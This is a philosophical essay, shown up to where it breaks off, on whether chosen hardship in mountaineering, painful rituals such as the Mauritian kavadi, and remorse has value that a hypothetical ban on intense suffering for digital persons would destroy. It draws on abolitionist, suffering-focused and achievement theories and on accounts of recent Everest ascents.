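# Whether chosen hardship and ordeals have a value that a ban on suffering would destroy

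## What the ban would forbid and what is claimed for chosen suffering

Chosen suffering is suffering that a person takes on, or refuses to give up, when there is an easier option. Mountaineers return to peaks where they were cold and frightened. Some pilgrims pierce their skin, believers in many religions fast, and some artists hold that their work needs their misery. Plenty of bereaved people would turn down a pill that ended their grief. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such suffering worth having. Abolitionists, who want to use technology to end suffering, hold that it has no worth in itself and that people could have whatever is good in these experiences without it. Their critics suspect that ending the suffering would also remove some of the good.

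The disagreement matters more for digital persons, meaning conscious minds with a person's abilities that run on computers, such as an emulated human brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but whoever ran such a mind might be able to make intense suffering impossible for it, and a law could require them to. A law against grief above a certain strength might therefore work for digital persons, whereas a law against human grief would be absurd because nobody could obey it.

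### Pain and suffering

Writers define "suffering" differently, and which ordeals are in dispute depends on the definition. The philosopher Michael Brady takes suffering to be an unpleasant experience that the person minds. *Suffering as Experiential* (Brady 2022) explains minding as having an "occurrent" desire that the experience stop, meaning a desire that is drawing the person's attention or moving them to act at that moment. *Like a Fly Against a Pane of Glass* (Düringer 2023), which compares recent theories of suffering, gives the example of a mild itch. People would like it to go away, but they don't usually suffer from it.

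Jennifer Corns, also at Glasgow, thinks that suffering need not be a feeling. Her *Pain and Suffering* (2024) defines it as a significant disruption to agency. On this account, an agent is an individual that can use its capacities to change its surroundings, in keeping with the norms for that kind of agent. A human being is several kinds of agent at once: a living body, a friend, a parent, an earner. Illness disrupts some of these and bankruptcy disrupts others, whether or not the person has noticed.

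On both accounts, pain and suffering are distinct. Corns gives the example of someone who bumps an elbow on a door frame and feels a twinge. The twinge is a pain, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the person suffered. On Corns's account, the twinge doesn't stop the person from doing anything that matters, and on Brady's, it is over before the person actively wants it to end.

Brady and Corns disagree about cases such as falling in love. Brady points out that new lovers can't eat, sleep or think straight, and that they neglect their friends and their work, so their agency is disrupted even though they feel wonderful. Corns accepts that on her account suffering is constant and inevitable, since nobody can live up to all the norms of all their roles. A ban based on that account would have to outlaw love affairs and unnoticed financial losses, which makes it a poor basis for a prohibition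 even if it may be defensible as a theory of suffering. A ban on suffering makes sense only if suffering is an unpleasant experience that the person minds having. Pain that the person does not mind is then not suffering.

By this definition, people who suffer want their suffering to stop, but they can still choose it because the wish and the choice are about different things. A marathon runner at the twentieth mile can strongly want the burning in the legs to end and want just as strongly to finish the race. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) instead reserves "suffering" for states that feel bad overall, so a sore but happy hiker does not suffer at all. On Brady's definition, the hiker suffers a little if the soreness is bothersome enough. The difference between the definitions matters less as suffering gets worse, because people in agony seldom feel good overall.

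### The terms of the ban

The suffering ban is a hypothetical, permanent rule that no digital person may undergo intense suffering, even by choice. No legislature has adopted it, though there are proposals to restrict digital suffering. Because the ban is permanent, nobody could lift it later if it turned out to have destroyed something valuable. It applies only to digital persons, so a human climber could still choose to suffer intensely from cold, but a digital climber could not. Even a digital person who fully understood an ordeal, wanted it and formally consented to it would be forbidden to undergo it.

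"Intense" means above the level of severity at which the ban applies. Milder hardship stays legal, so the ban's effect depends almost entirely on where legislators set that level. If they set it just above nuisance, the ban covers heartbreak, stage fright and the last miles of a marathon, but if they set it at severe burns, the ban leaves nearly all sport and most of religion alone. There is no agreed scale for setting the level. Düringer reports that the philosopher Tom McClelland makes "a suitable threshold of severity" part of the definition of suffering, which requires a threshold but does not specify one.

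The ban's limit would also apply to experiences rather than activities, so it would allow fasting but cap how bad a fast could get. Vinding observes that a long burn from an object at 100 degrees Celsius can become unbearable when a brief one at 200 degrees does not, because the same stimulus feels worse over time. Similarly, a digital person might begin a fast well within the law and reach the limit on the third day. It is hard to say whether a capped fast would be worth as much to the person fasting.

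### The abolitionist case

The best-known abolitionist, David Pearce, wrote the online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He wants to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals, and thinks that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will make this possible. Abolitionists often compare their project to anaesthesia. In a 2006 magazine article, *The End of Suffering*, Power recalls that Zurich once outlawed anaesthetics and that Charles Delucena Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, thought labour pains a desirable expression of the life force. Pearce expects defences of emotional pain to look just as quaint one day. He may be right, but a surgical patient wants the tumour out and has no reason to want to feel the knife, and the two sides dispute whether the same is true of a pilgrim or a mourner.

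Pearce's argument relies on the distinction between intrinsic value, which something has if it is good in itself, apart from its effects, and instrumental value, which it has if it is good because of what it brings about. Pearce holds that suffering is intrinsically bad and that any value it has is instrumental. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Power interviewed, gives the standard example of a hand on a hot stove. The pain is useful because it makes the person pull the hand away, and anyone who removed the pain would have to replace it with something else that had the same effect.

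Pearce proposes replacing pain with what he calls gradients of bliss. A person would always feel good, and rises and falls within that range would guide their behaviour. Touching a hot stove would lower their mood from delight to mere contentment, and that drop would be enough to make them pull their hand away. The case of Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland who has lived with almost no pain or anxiety, offers some evidence on how far this could work. Pearce also makes a more general argument in HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics on the manifesto's website. Engineers already build robots that detect and avoid damaging stimuli without feeling anything. He argues that if a machine can do what pain does without feeling it, a person could lose the feeling and keep the benefit.

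The robots show that avoiding damage doesn't require pain. They are much weaker evidence about remorse, or about the kind of self-examination that people do in bad times. Pearce concedes on the same page that unpleasantness might turn out to be indispensable for certain acts of judgement or introspection, and that abolitionism would then have "a more restricted appeal". This is a large concession, because most defenders of chosen suffering have these uses in mind rather than the avoidance of injury.

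Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, understands suffering as distress at a threat to something one cares about, and argues that it adds little moral weight of its own. It seems to matter more because it so often accompanies other interests that do matter. If he is right, a ban on suffering has the wrong target, and a legislator should look after the health, freedom or companionship that people suffer from lacking. But his argument also weakens the case for valuing chosen suffering, since it implies that a climber who lost only the suffering would lose little.

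Popular opinion is against Pearce, at least on one measure. Power cites a poll for a BBC television series in which 72% of people said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy and had no side effects. In the same poll, 81% wanted the government to aim at the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. These answers are compatible, because one can value happiness and still not want to get it from a drug. But the question was about adding happiness, and a person who refuses that might well accept an end to agony.

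### Pearce on compulsion

Pearce advocates an end only to *involuntary* suffering, so he does not ask for anything like the suffering ban. Another entry in HedWeb's *Objections* deals with the complaint that some people will always choose to be miserable, and that abolitionists must therefore either force them to be happy or give up. Pearce replies that this confuses prescription with prediction. He would let people keep misery they choose, but he predicts that all suffering will end, because he thinks our descendants will be no keener on emotional pain than we are on surgery without an anaesthetic.

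His main argument against compulsion is that even a hint of force distresses most people, so a utilitarian who tried to impose happiness would cause unhappiness and undermine the project. He thinks the fear of being made happy against our will is already one of the biggest obstacles to it. He adds that the freedom to choose one's own level of well-being is among the most persuasive arguments for abolition, and an abolitionist who took that freedom away would lose the argument.

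These are good reasons in present circumstances, but they don't rule out force in others. Pearce raises the possibility that a more advanced intelligence would see us as we see toddlers, hurting ourselves because we don't understand our own interests, and asks whether it should let us carry on. He writes, "As libertarians, we must presumably answer yes", but immediately admits that this is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism. And if the case against force is that it upsets people, that case is weaker for digital people under the ban, who could resent it only up to the legal limit on suffering. Someone who thinks the ban would still wrong them needs a different objection, for example that adults have a right to make certain choices about their own lives whatever the effect on their mood. On that view, the ban would take away a freedom people have a right to, even if every ordeal it prevented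 was worthless.

### Extreme suffering and consent

A stronger case for the ban comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give first priority to reducing suffering. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) includes theories on which nothing else matters as well as theories that weigh suffering against rights, autonomy and positive well-being. Vinding himself holds that no good can outweigh the very worst suffering. If he is right, it seems that reaching a summit or having a vision of God could never justify such suffering, and that a legislator need not defer to people who are willing to endure it for those ends.

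Yet Vinding is concerned with what he calls unendurable suffering, which is so bad that the sufferer cannot consent to it however hard they try, and finds, if only for a moment, that no good could outweigh it. One of his cases is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was terribly burned in a propane explosion in 1973 and whom doctors treated for fourteen months against his repeated wish to die. Cowart went on to earn a law degree, marry and lead what he considered a happy life, and still said that it would have been better to let him die. Nobody who respects Cowart's judgement can say that his later happiness made up for the agony. But the case is so strong because it relies on respect for the sufferer's own judgement, and the same respect is due to someone who judges that their suffering was outweighed. Vinding accordingly gives lower priority to intense suffering that the sufferer can consent to.

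A person who agrees to an ordeal may also stop consenting partway through. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines someone who accepts ten minutes of suffering in return for a later reward. The person stands by the bargain for nine and a half minutes, but in the worst half-minute, overwhelmed by agony and terror, wishes never to have made it. Tomasik sides with the person as they are in that half-minute. He thinks each moment of a life has something like its own standpoint, and that a person's agreement in the comfortable moments before and after cannot authorize the torment. In another essay on the site, he uses this idea to set the threshold of unbearable suffering by asking whether the person, during the experience, would press a button marked "Stop" or one marked "Continue".

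The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that views of this kind forbid bargains that everyone wants. If everybody would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, a strict opponent of suffering must still forbid the trade, although it makes each person better off. Tomasik largely concedes the point, and thinks the trade is acceptable, maybe even good, if people endorse it throughout, including while it hurts. But he warns that many trades that seem to exchange suffering for happiness do not. People who go to the gym may be accepting one discomfort to escape a worse one, such as restlessness or shame about their bodies.

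So the suffering-focused case, in the consent-based form that Tomasik and Vinding give it, does not reach all of what the ban forbids. It condemns an ordeal that the person would stop if they could, and it has no strong complaint against one that the person affirms at every moment. What it rules out is relying on a signature given beforehand. (A theory on which only the amount of suffering counts would go further, and would count an accepted agony as a loss like any other.)

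Vinding's practical argument does support a blanket rule. He argues that outsiders usually can't tell whether someone's suffering is bearable, and that bearable suffering tends to get worse, so it is sensible to stay well away from the point where it becomes unbearable. This is a reason for a safety margin, and its strength depends on how reliably a digital person in difficulty could stop the ordeal. A working "Stop" button would weaken the argument considerably but not entirely, since terror or pride might keep someone from pressing it.

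### Three claims for chosen suffering

People who defend chosen suffering may be making any of three claims, which the ban threatens to different degrees.

One claim, which hardly anybody believes, is that suffering is good in itself. Pearce remarks that even philosophers who reject utilitarianism don't usually find value in how suffering feels. For example, no one regrets that a dentist has cured a pointless toothache.

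A more common claim is that suffering is a useful means of becoming patient, brave or able to understand others. According to Stonestreet's review of Brady's book *Suffering and Virtue*, which has the same title, Brady argues that human beings need suffering to develop strength of character and to cope with illness and loss. Stonestreet asks whether a world in which nobody needed these virtues would be better than one in which people acquire them painfully. She suggests that it might be, but that we would not recognise its inhabitants as human. This answer is weaker for a digital person than for us. A means is only as valuable as the need for it, and a digital person may have other needs, or other ways to become patient.

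The remaining claim is that suffering, though bad on its own, is a necessary part of some good whole that would be worse without it. Brady, for example, argues that something intrinsically bad can belong to an intrinsically good relation because it is the fitting response to something bad in the world. Philosophers since G. E. Moore, who made the idea famous in 1903, have called such a whole an organic unity because its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

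Some invented numbers make the idea clearer. A driver injures a cyclist, feels awful about it, apologises and pays for the treatment. Let the apology and the payment be worth +10, and let the driver's remorse, which hurts, be worth −4 taken alone. Simple addition gives 6. A pill that removed the remorse and left the rest untouched would then be an improvement, from 6 to 10. Someone who believes in organic unities adds a further term for the way the remorse answers to the harm. If that term is +7, the whole is worth

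10 − 4 + 7 = 13,

and the pill would now do damage, bringing 13 down to 10. But if the term is only +3, the whole is worth 9. It is still an organic unity, because 9 is not 6, and yet the pill would still be an improvement. A bad part makes a whole better only if what the combination adds is greater than the badness of the part. As the suffering gets more intense, the combination has to add more and more to keep up. Vinding's view of unendurable suffering is in effect that nothing it could add would ever be enough.

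The removal test is used to find out which claim a case supports. We imagine the case without the suffering but with everything else unchanged, and check whether the value survives. If the driver would never have apologised without remorse, that alone shows only that the remorse was a means, because in the test we imagine the apology happening some other way. If something is still missing when the driver apologises, pays and is careful in future, all without remorse, then the remorse was part of the good and not just a cause of it.

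Removing the pain while keeping everything else may not always be possible. Remorse, for example, may simply be the painful recognition of having done wrong, in which case removing the pain removes the remorse. The fair comparison is then between remorse and its best painless substitute, such as a clear and steady belief that one did wrong and a firm intention to put it right. Whether anything is lost depends on how good that substitute is.

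It also matters how much suffering is removed, and Brady and Corns disagree about this. Corns objected that the unpleasant feeling of remorse already moves people to make amends, and that minding the feeling, or wishing it would stop, adds nothing useful and may even tempt the wrongdoer to harden their heart. On that view one could remove the minding, and with it the suffering, without losing anything useful. Brady answers that mild remorse for a terrible wrong is the wrong response, and that the feeling has to be strong enough for the person to mind it a good deal. The ban would remove only the part of the feeling and the minding that lies above the threshold. If Brady is right, a driver who had killed a cyclist and could feel no more than moderately bad about it would be missing something, even after making every apology. An abolitionist can reply that the gravity of a wrong might register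 in other ways, such as how long the driver thinks about it or how much the driver gives up to make amends, and that none of these has to hurt very much.

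## Mountaineering: is the misery part of the achievement?

People who write about climbing high mountains mostly describe a dreadful time. The economist George Loewenstein used their accounts in *Because It Is There* (1999) to challenge utility theory, which explains people's choices by the satisfaction they expect. In the Pocket article *Hedonism is overrated*, the psychologist Paul Bloom quotes Loewenstein's verdict that serious mountaineering seems to be "unrelenting misery from end to end". Climbers' diaries describe frostbite, snow-blindness, hunger and fear, as well as boredom, because a party waiting for the weather may spend many hours in a small, smelly tent.

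Company doesn't seem to make up for the misery. In *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* (2013), Neal Cole summarizes Loewenstein's argument that older climbing books are full of comradeship, while more recent ones describe loneliness and friends who became enemies. Loewenstein thought the recent authors were more honest.

### Why climbers go back

Climbers do not explain well why they climb. John Thackray, in *The Psychological Utility of Mountaineering*, calls George Mallory's famous answer, "Because it is there", a cry of despair. Some climbers want fame, though few like to admit it. Loewenstein proposed four other motives.

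One motive is self-signalling, or proving something to oneself. People want to believe that they are tough or brave, and they look to their own behaviour for evidence. Joining a gym is poor evidence of being fit, since many members never go, but nobody can fake a climb. Climbing is a costly signal, meaning that it shows commitment because uncommitted people would not find it worth the hardship. Another motive is finishing what one has started. Cole reports that this can become "summit fever", in which climbers continue past their agreed turnaround time although they know it could kill them.

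Loewenstein's other two motives are mastery and meaning. People like doing what they are good at, and a sense of control reduces fear and makes pain easier to tolerate. As for meaning, he noticed that climbers who had nearly died almost always wanted to give more of themselves to their families and friends and less to their careers.

Of the four, only self-signalling obviously benefits from misery, and even there anything very demanding would do, such as years of training. A person can finish a project or master a skill in comfort, and the thought of death seems to have changed the priorities of those who nearly died. So Loewenstein may be right that climbers don't climb for pleasure, but it doesn't follow that they want the misery. His evidence is also biased, because someone writing a book about a mountain has good reason to dwell on the worst of it. In more recent research, described in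 the University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025), Christopher Newman and his colleagues conclude that climbers get their deepest fulfilment from preparation, teamwork and skilful handling of risk.

### Bloom and the hedonist

Bloom thinks mountaineering counts against hedonism, the view that people want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He holds that people also want meaningful lives, and that anxiety, conflict and often pain are part of what makes a pursuit meaningful. His evidence is mostly correlational. People who call their lives meaningful report more worry than people who call their lives happy, and the countries whose citizens report the most meaning tend to be poor. The jobs people find most meaningful, such as medicine and the clergy, often involve other people's pain. But a doctor's work matters because the patients are in trouble,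 and it distresses the doctor for the same reason, so the distress could accompany the meaning without adding to it.

Bloom's claim also gets weaker when he spells it out. In the IAI interview *The pleasure of suffering*, he says that suffering is intrinsic to meaning, but immediately offers "effort, struggle, concern, and the like" as a milder version. He uses "suffering" broadly enough to include hot baths and spicy food. He also doubts that more suffering brings more meaning, and suspects that a pursuit only has to pass some threshold. If that threshold is lower than the level at which the ban applies, a digital climber could have all the meaning Bloom has in mind without breaking the law.

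Hedonists have an answer to the mountaineering case anyway, which is that the pleasure comes later. Climbers call this "type 2 fun", meaning fun that is only fun in retrospect. Memory helps. Cole reports that some climbers noticed their memory of an expedition change almost as soon as they reached a goal. He connects this with the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending, and hardly at all by how long it lasted. (People also tend to value a thing more because they suffered to get it, which psychologists call effort justification.)

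Suppose an expedition lasts forty days. To invent some numbers, let 38 of the days be worth −3 each, the summit day +8 and the journey home +6. The total is

38 × (−3) + 8 + 6 = −100.

A climber who judged the trip by averaging its best moment (8) and its end (6) would remember it as a 7. If the memory then gave pleasure worth 0.1 a day, the total pleasure from remembering would equal the misery after 1,000 days and exceed it from then on.

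In *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, Suleyman Moollan objects that climbers often fail and still go back, though they have no happy memory of a summit, and that hardly anyone would try the hardest routes if the pleasure depended on getting to the top. These are fair points against a hedonist who thinks only summits are pleasant to remember, but a climber who turned round in a storm and got home alive also has an intense moment and a good ending to look back on. Moollan concedes that a determined hedonist can always insist there must be enough pleasure somewhere, but evidence could then hardly count against the theory.

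Selective memory causes a different problem for people who defend the misery. They rely on climbers' judgement that it was worth it, which climbers usually make at home. Loewenstein found several who admitted that, when they came to write, they could no longer convey what it had been like. People who are warm and fed are bad at imagining extreme cold and hunger, even their own. So climbers may judge the ordeal poorly both when they sign up for the expedition and when they later endorse it. This gives some support to Brian Tomasik's view that what counts is whether the sufferer would stop the experience while it is happening.

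### Bradford on difficulty

If the value of a climb isn't pleasure, it might be achievement. In *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford works out what an achievement is and why it is worth having. She starts by observing that every achievement has a process that ends in a product. But a process and a product aren't enough to make an achievement, since an acorn grows into an oak and achieves nothing. The product also doesn't have to be valuable. Merely being on top of a mountain has no value, yet the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement.

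One thing the acorn lacks is difficulty. Tying one's shoelaces is no achievement for most people, but it is one for a man with one arm, because it is hard for him. Bradford's example for mountaineering is a passenger who lands on the summit of Everest by helicopter. The passenger gets to the same place as a climber but achieves hardly anything by getting there.

Her last condition is competence, because someone who works very hard at a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of how to reach it isn't achieving anything. She considers requiring a method that reliably works, but rejects this because real achievements can depend heavily on luck, as the development of penicillin did. The person only needs to know well enough what they are doing. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product.

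Bradford explains why difficulty is good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will. Doing something difficult takes effort, which exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she regards the two together as an organic unity, so a person could not get the same value by spending the morning on something that took only willpower and the afternoon on something that took only thought.

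This argument doesn't require effort to be painful. Bradford's other examples include winning at chess, baking a soufflé and growing a bonsai tree, which are difficult but seldom agonising. She also points to hobbies such as brewing beer at home. People do this when they could buy better beer, which suggests that they value the difficulty for its own sake, and most seem to enjoy it.

The helicopter is therefore a poor test of whether suffering matters, because it takes away the cold and fear along with the effort and skill. A fairer test is a climber who makes every move and decision, tries just as hard, and doesn't mind any of it. On Bradford's theory, that climber has achieved as much as one who was wretched throughout.

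There is a complication. Some of the effort on a mountain goes into carrying on when one badly wants to stop. If the wish to stop disappeared, so would the effort of resisting it, and the climb would be easier. On Bradford's account some suffering thus contributes to an achievement by making it more difficult. But it has no special status as a source of difficulty. An overhang or a tricky piece of route-finding also demands effort, and a climber who no longer suffered could make up the loss by choosing a harder route. (Bradford's comparison of two novelists, one of whom struggles much more than the other to write an equally good book, and Sukaina Hirji's criticism of her theory bear on the same question in the arts.)

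Bradford's emphasis on effort also has an awkward consequence. The reviewer raises the case of a virtuoso violinist who plays a nearly impossible piece with ease. Bradford answers that the performance is an achievement compared with what other violinists can do, though it is nothing special by the player's own standards. By the same reasoning, a client who struggles to the summit may have achieved more, by his own standards, than the guide who climbed easily beside him. Many climbers would probably admire the guide. If so, they value skill in its own right, and skill tends to reduce both effort and misery.

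### Everest in a week

In May 2025 four British climbers in effect tested what happens when some of the hardship of climbing Everest is removed. They left London on 16 May, reached the summit on 21 May and were home two days later (Newsday, 2025). Climbers usually need about 40 days, mostly to get used to the thin air. Vedrana Simicevic (2025), in *When climbing the world's tallest mountains, what counts as cheating?*, describes how the Austrian guide Lukas Furtenbach shortened the process. His clients spent ten weeks at home sleeping and training with reduced oxygen. About two weeks before they left, a German hospital gave them a low dose of xenon, an anaesthetic gas that may stimulate the body to make the hormone erythropoietin, which prompts it to produce red blood cells. Each client paid 150,000 euros.

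The Sherpas and the photographer who went with the xenon climbers had no xenon themselves. ExplorersWeb's *Xenon Climbers Summit Everest in Five Days from Home* explains that they had already been on the mountain for six weeks, adjusting to the altitude in the ordinary way.

Furtenbach defends xenon on grounds of safety. Climbers normally get used to the altitude by going up and down the lower part of the mountain several times, and each trip exposes them to danger, so fewer trips should mean fewer deaths. He also argues that anyone who wants to ban xenon should, to be consistent, ban everything else that helps, from bottled oxygen to dexamethasone, a steroid that climbers take against altitude sickness. His company does seem to run safe expeditions. *Everest Guide Calls for Safety Reform After Sherpa Was Left to Die* (Evan Quarnstrom, 2026) reports that the company took 71 clients to the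 top without an accident in the 2026 season, when five people died on Everest. That record isn't evidence that xenon contributed to their safety.

The international climbing federation (UIAA) had opposed using xenon months before the ascent. Its medical commission's *Statement on xenon and high-altitude mountaineering* found no evidence that the gas improves performance in the mountains. It warned that even slight sedation is dangerous at altitude, and that unmonitored use could impair breathing or kill. Furtenbach called the statement unscientific. After the climb, Nepal's mountaineering department announced an investigation.

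In *Subanesthetic xenon increases erythropoietin levels in humans and remains traceable*, Ney, Stoppe and colleagues (2015) had healthy volunteers breathe either 30% xenon or a control gas for an hour, and found that xenon raised erythropoietin, which peaked after 24 hours. But the hormone helps a climber only if it leads to more red blood cells. In Uphill Athlete's *Xenon Gas and High-Altitude Performance*, the altitude researcher Peter Hackett describes a four-week study of athletes at low altitude in which erythropoietin rose temporarily but haemoglobin and performance did not improve.

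The xenon most likely did very little. Andrew Luks, a lung specialist and co-author of a later review, credits the low-oxygen tents and bottled oxygen. UW Medicine's *Xenon gas does not help elite climbers* reports his view that the climbers used oxygen all the way from base camp. Furtenbach told Simicevic that they started only at 19,700 feet, about 6,000 metres, in which case xenon could have contributed more. However, Andrew Ushakov reached the summit two days before the British team, less than four days after leaving New York, and he says he used oxygen and low-oxygen training but no xenon.

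None of the critics Simicevic interviewed complained that the four men had suffered too little. Several were concerned with skill. Hackett said the fast ascents showed that the problem on Everest is coping with thin air and no longer really climbing. Mingma Gyalje Sherpa, who has climbed all fourteen of the 8,000-metre peaks without bottled oxygen, wants clients to make at least one practice trip to Camp 2 so that they learn how their bodies behave at altitude. He values the extra weeks for what people learn in them. Hackett also asked why anyone was in such a rush, and thought that many clients now have more money than time. The Slovenian climber Marko Prezelj missed the unknown, which he thinks disappears when somebody else has fixed the ropes and 500 people are on the route.

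The complaint about fairness is harder to understand, since the four Britons weren't racing anyone. The American guide Adrian Ballinger accepts bottled oxygen for paying clients but sees no reason to use a substance "banned as doping". The World Anti-Doping Agency prohibits xenon, but the UIAA points out that the agency's rules don't apply to high-altitude mountaineering. The philosopher Bernard Suits offers a better explanation of the complaint. He argued that playing a game means accepting rules against the most efficient means, because without those rules there would be no game. In his story, Edmund Hillary struggles to the top of Everest and meets a man who took an escalator up the other side. The man has wronged nobody, but if Hillary had known about the escalator, he would have had to rule it out or find another mountain. Climbers disagree about which aids to rule out. The Piolet d'Or,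 the sport's most prestigious award, does not consider ascents with bottled oxygen or fixed ropes. Steve House, an American known for climbing light and fast, sees nothing wrong with using oxygen or xenon as long as people understand that it is tourism and not alpinism.

Furtenbach is right that xenon is no worse than oxygen, but the strictest climbers already agree and reject both. They object to aids that make the climb easier or more predictable. These aids would also have made it less unpleasant, and critics could have been objecting to that without saying so. Two climbs of the north face of Jannu, a 7,710-metre peak in Nepal, help test this. A Russian team of ten took 55 days to climb it with large amounts of fixed rope. Three Americans later spent seven days on the wall without that support and won a Piolet d'Or. Nobody measured how much either team suffered, but if climbers admired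 sheer quantity of hardship, the 55-day climb should have counted for more.

### Risk, and a summit nobody reached

Ebert and Robertson (2013), in *A Plea for Risk*, argue that mountaineering is worth doing partly because of the danger, whereas philosophers who defend it usually say it is worth doing despite the danger. They are answering Kevin Krein, who thinks that risk is only a means to things like exhilaration and contact with nature. Krein points out that anyone who just wanted a thrill could get it more easily by driving fast. Ebert and Robertson reply that this would be a different thrill, because what a climber feels high on an exposed face, far from help, depends on being in that situation and coping with it. On their view, the risk is therefore part of the experience and not only its cause.

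They think risk is good only when a climber takes it competently, which means having good grounds for thinking that it is manageable and then managing it with skill. Somebody who takes a stupid risk and survives by luck gets no credit. They say the competent climber is intensely aware of the surroundings and has the satisfaction of acting effectively where a mistake would be serious.

This shows that mountaineering without risk would be a different experience, but not that it would be worse. To show that it would be worse, Ebert and Robertson rely on climbers who say that safer pursuits don't fulfil them. One of their examples is Louis Lachenal, who got frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna and could never climb seriously again. He looked for a substitute in dangerous driving and didn't find one. But driving gave him plenty of danger, so he must have missed something other than danger,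 such as the mountains or the skill he had spent years acquiring.

Ebert and Robertson also find it hard to see how something that gives mountaineering its value could make it unjustified. But risk might add to the value of a climb and still do more harm than good. They mention in a footnote that House has shared a rope with 19 people who have since died.

Unlike the helicopter passenger, Voytek Kurtyka and Robert Schauer made the climb but never reached the summit. In 1985 they climbed the 2,500-metre Shining Wall of Gasherbrum IV. A storm then pinned them down for two days about 100 metres below the top, without food or water, and they only just managed to descend. Mountaineers count this among the greatest climbs of the twentieth century. Kurtyka regretted missing the summit for years, but later came to see the ascent as a work of art and the missing summit as part of it. Bradford's theory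 makes it easier to see how the climb could be an achievement, because the product of an achievement needs no value of its own, and getting up the wall can serve as the product.

Climbers would probably admire the ascent almost as much if, instead of spending those two days in the storm, the two men had had clear skies and walked up the last 100 metres after a good meal. They would still have climbed the same wall in the same style. They would not have had to get down half-starved, which was a separate feat, and people might tell the story less often.

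### Cold, fear, exhaustion and danger

The removal test gives different results for different parts of mountaineering's misery. Cold seems to matter a great deal to some climbers. Desnivel's *Jost Kobusch ya está en Nepal para intentar de nuevo el Everest* (2026) reported in October that Kobusch, a German climber, was back for another winter attempt on the mountain's west ridge, alone and without bottled oxygen. He had reached 7,537 metres in December 2024. But cold is an obstacle as well as a feeling, because it makes fingers clumsy and leaves less room for error. A drug that removed only the distress would leave that obstacle in place, and would take little away from the achievement as long as something else warned the climber of frostbite. Climbers happily wear warmer boots than their predecessors did. The Americans on Jannu shared a single sleeping bag to save weight, and presumably would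 have taken three if weight hadn't mattered.

Fear is different because it is directed at something. It is a fitting response to a dangerous place, and a climber who felt no unease at all might be failing to take in the danger. Bloom similarly insists that a risk has to weigh on the person who takes it. But it doesn't have to weigh very heavily. People admire climbers who stay calm, and the sense of control that comes with mastery makes climbers less afraid. So fear doesn't seem to have to match the danger in the way that Brady thinks remorse should match the wrong. An accurate sense of the danger seems worth keeping, along with enough apprehension to take it seriously. Terror could be eliminated, and most climbers would be safer without it.

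Exhaustion is the hardest misery to remove. Being exhausted partly means wanting to stop, so it counts as suffering on Brady's definition, and endurance means going on anyway. If the feeling went away but the muscles still failed at the same point, the climber would need just as much strength and planning but much less will. Moollan thinks mountains build resilience because there is no comfortable way to quit, since turning back is gruelling too. Still, climbers don't seem to require one another to feel the full force of exhaustion. Hermann Buhl took methamphetamine to stay awake on the way down from the first ascent of Nanga Parbat in 1953, and he is still a legend. A limit on how bad exhaustion could feel would still allow a good deal of endurance, but it would rule out the most extreme feats. A harder route would replace those only for someone who cared about difficulty in general rather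 than endurance in particular.

Danger doesn't depend on how a climber feels. Someone under an unstable ice cliff is in danger even while feeling wonderful, so a ban on suffering would not remove the danger. A digital climber could still risk being destroyed in a fall, provided that the fall did not hurt too much. A climber could also be as cold, tired and frightened as ever but, without knowing it, be on a rope that cannot break. If Ebert and Robertson are right, this climber has all of the misery but has lost part of what makes mountaineering worthwhile.

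## Painful rituals: the kavadi pilgrimage, fire-walking and hazing

Climbers put up with pain to get up a mountain, and most would welcome a warmer tent. In some rituals, people inflict the pain on purpose. People who walk to a temple with a skewer through both cheeks could make the walk without it, so they presumably think the skewer makes the walk worth more. Anthropologists have studied such rituals closely in Mauritius, an island in the Indian Ocean where Tamil Hindus perform the kavadi every year in honour of the god Murugan.

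A kavadi is a portable altar. In *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues (2019) measured some that were more than three metres tall and weighed up to 60 kilograms. After fasting and prayer, male devotees pierce their bodies with needles, hooks and rods, and then carry the altars for several hours. Some wear shoes of upright nails, and others pull a chariot as big as a minivan by hooks in their skin. At the end they climb a steep hill to the temple, where they put down the altars and have the metal taken out. Women carry a pot of milk or a miniature kavadi, and either are pierced with a single needle or wear a scarf over the mouth.

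Many devotees are keeping a vow to Murugan, having promised a kavadi in return for something they asked for, often a cure. Maňo and Xygalatas (2022), in *Ritual Form and Ritual Choice among Mauritian Hindus*, call the logic "almost contractual", since people look for a ritual whose demands are in proportion to their need. Fibiger (2018), in *Thaipusam Kavadī*, describes devotees who fear they have done wrong and hope for dispensation. But in UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, Xygalatas says the most common reason people give him for walking on fire or piercing themselves is that they have always done it.

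It is hard to find out how much the kavadi hurts. Else-Marie Jegindø, who did three months of fieldwork in Mauritius, told Aarhus University that the pierced participants don't feel great pain, even when they are pulling carts. They expect fasting and prayer to protect them, and people who expect little pain tend to feel little. However, they also have a reason to play it down, because a devotee who shows pain looks insincere or unworthy, as Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*. These researchers have often seen signs of suffering all the same, especially in younger participants. So some of these men probably suffer a good deal, while others feel pain that they don't mind, which isn't suffering.

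### Feeling healthier afterwards

Xygalatas and his colleagues tested whether the kavadi does people any good. They recruited 19 men who were going to carry an altar and be pierced, and 20 men from the same town and temple who were not. Two of the pierced men dropped out, leaving 37. The men wore an armband that recorded sleep, movement and the skin's electrical conductance, a measure of stress. They wore it for a week about three weeks before the ritual, a week during the festival and a week about three weeks after the ritual. They also measured their heart rates daily and, before and after the ritual, answered questions about their mood, health and quality of life.

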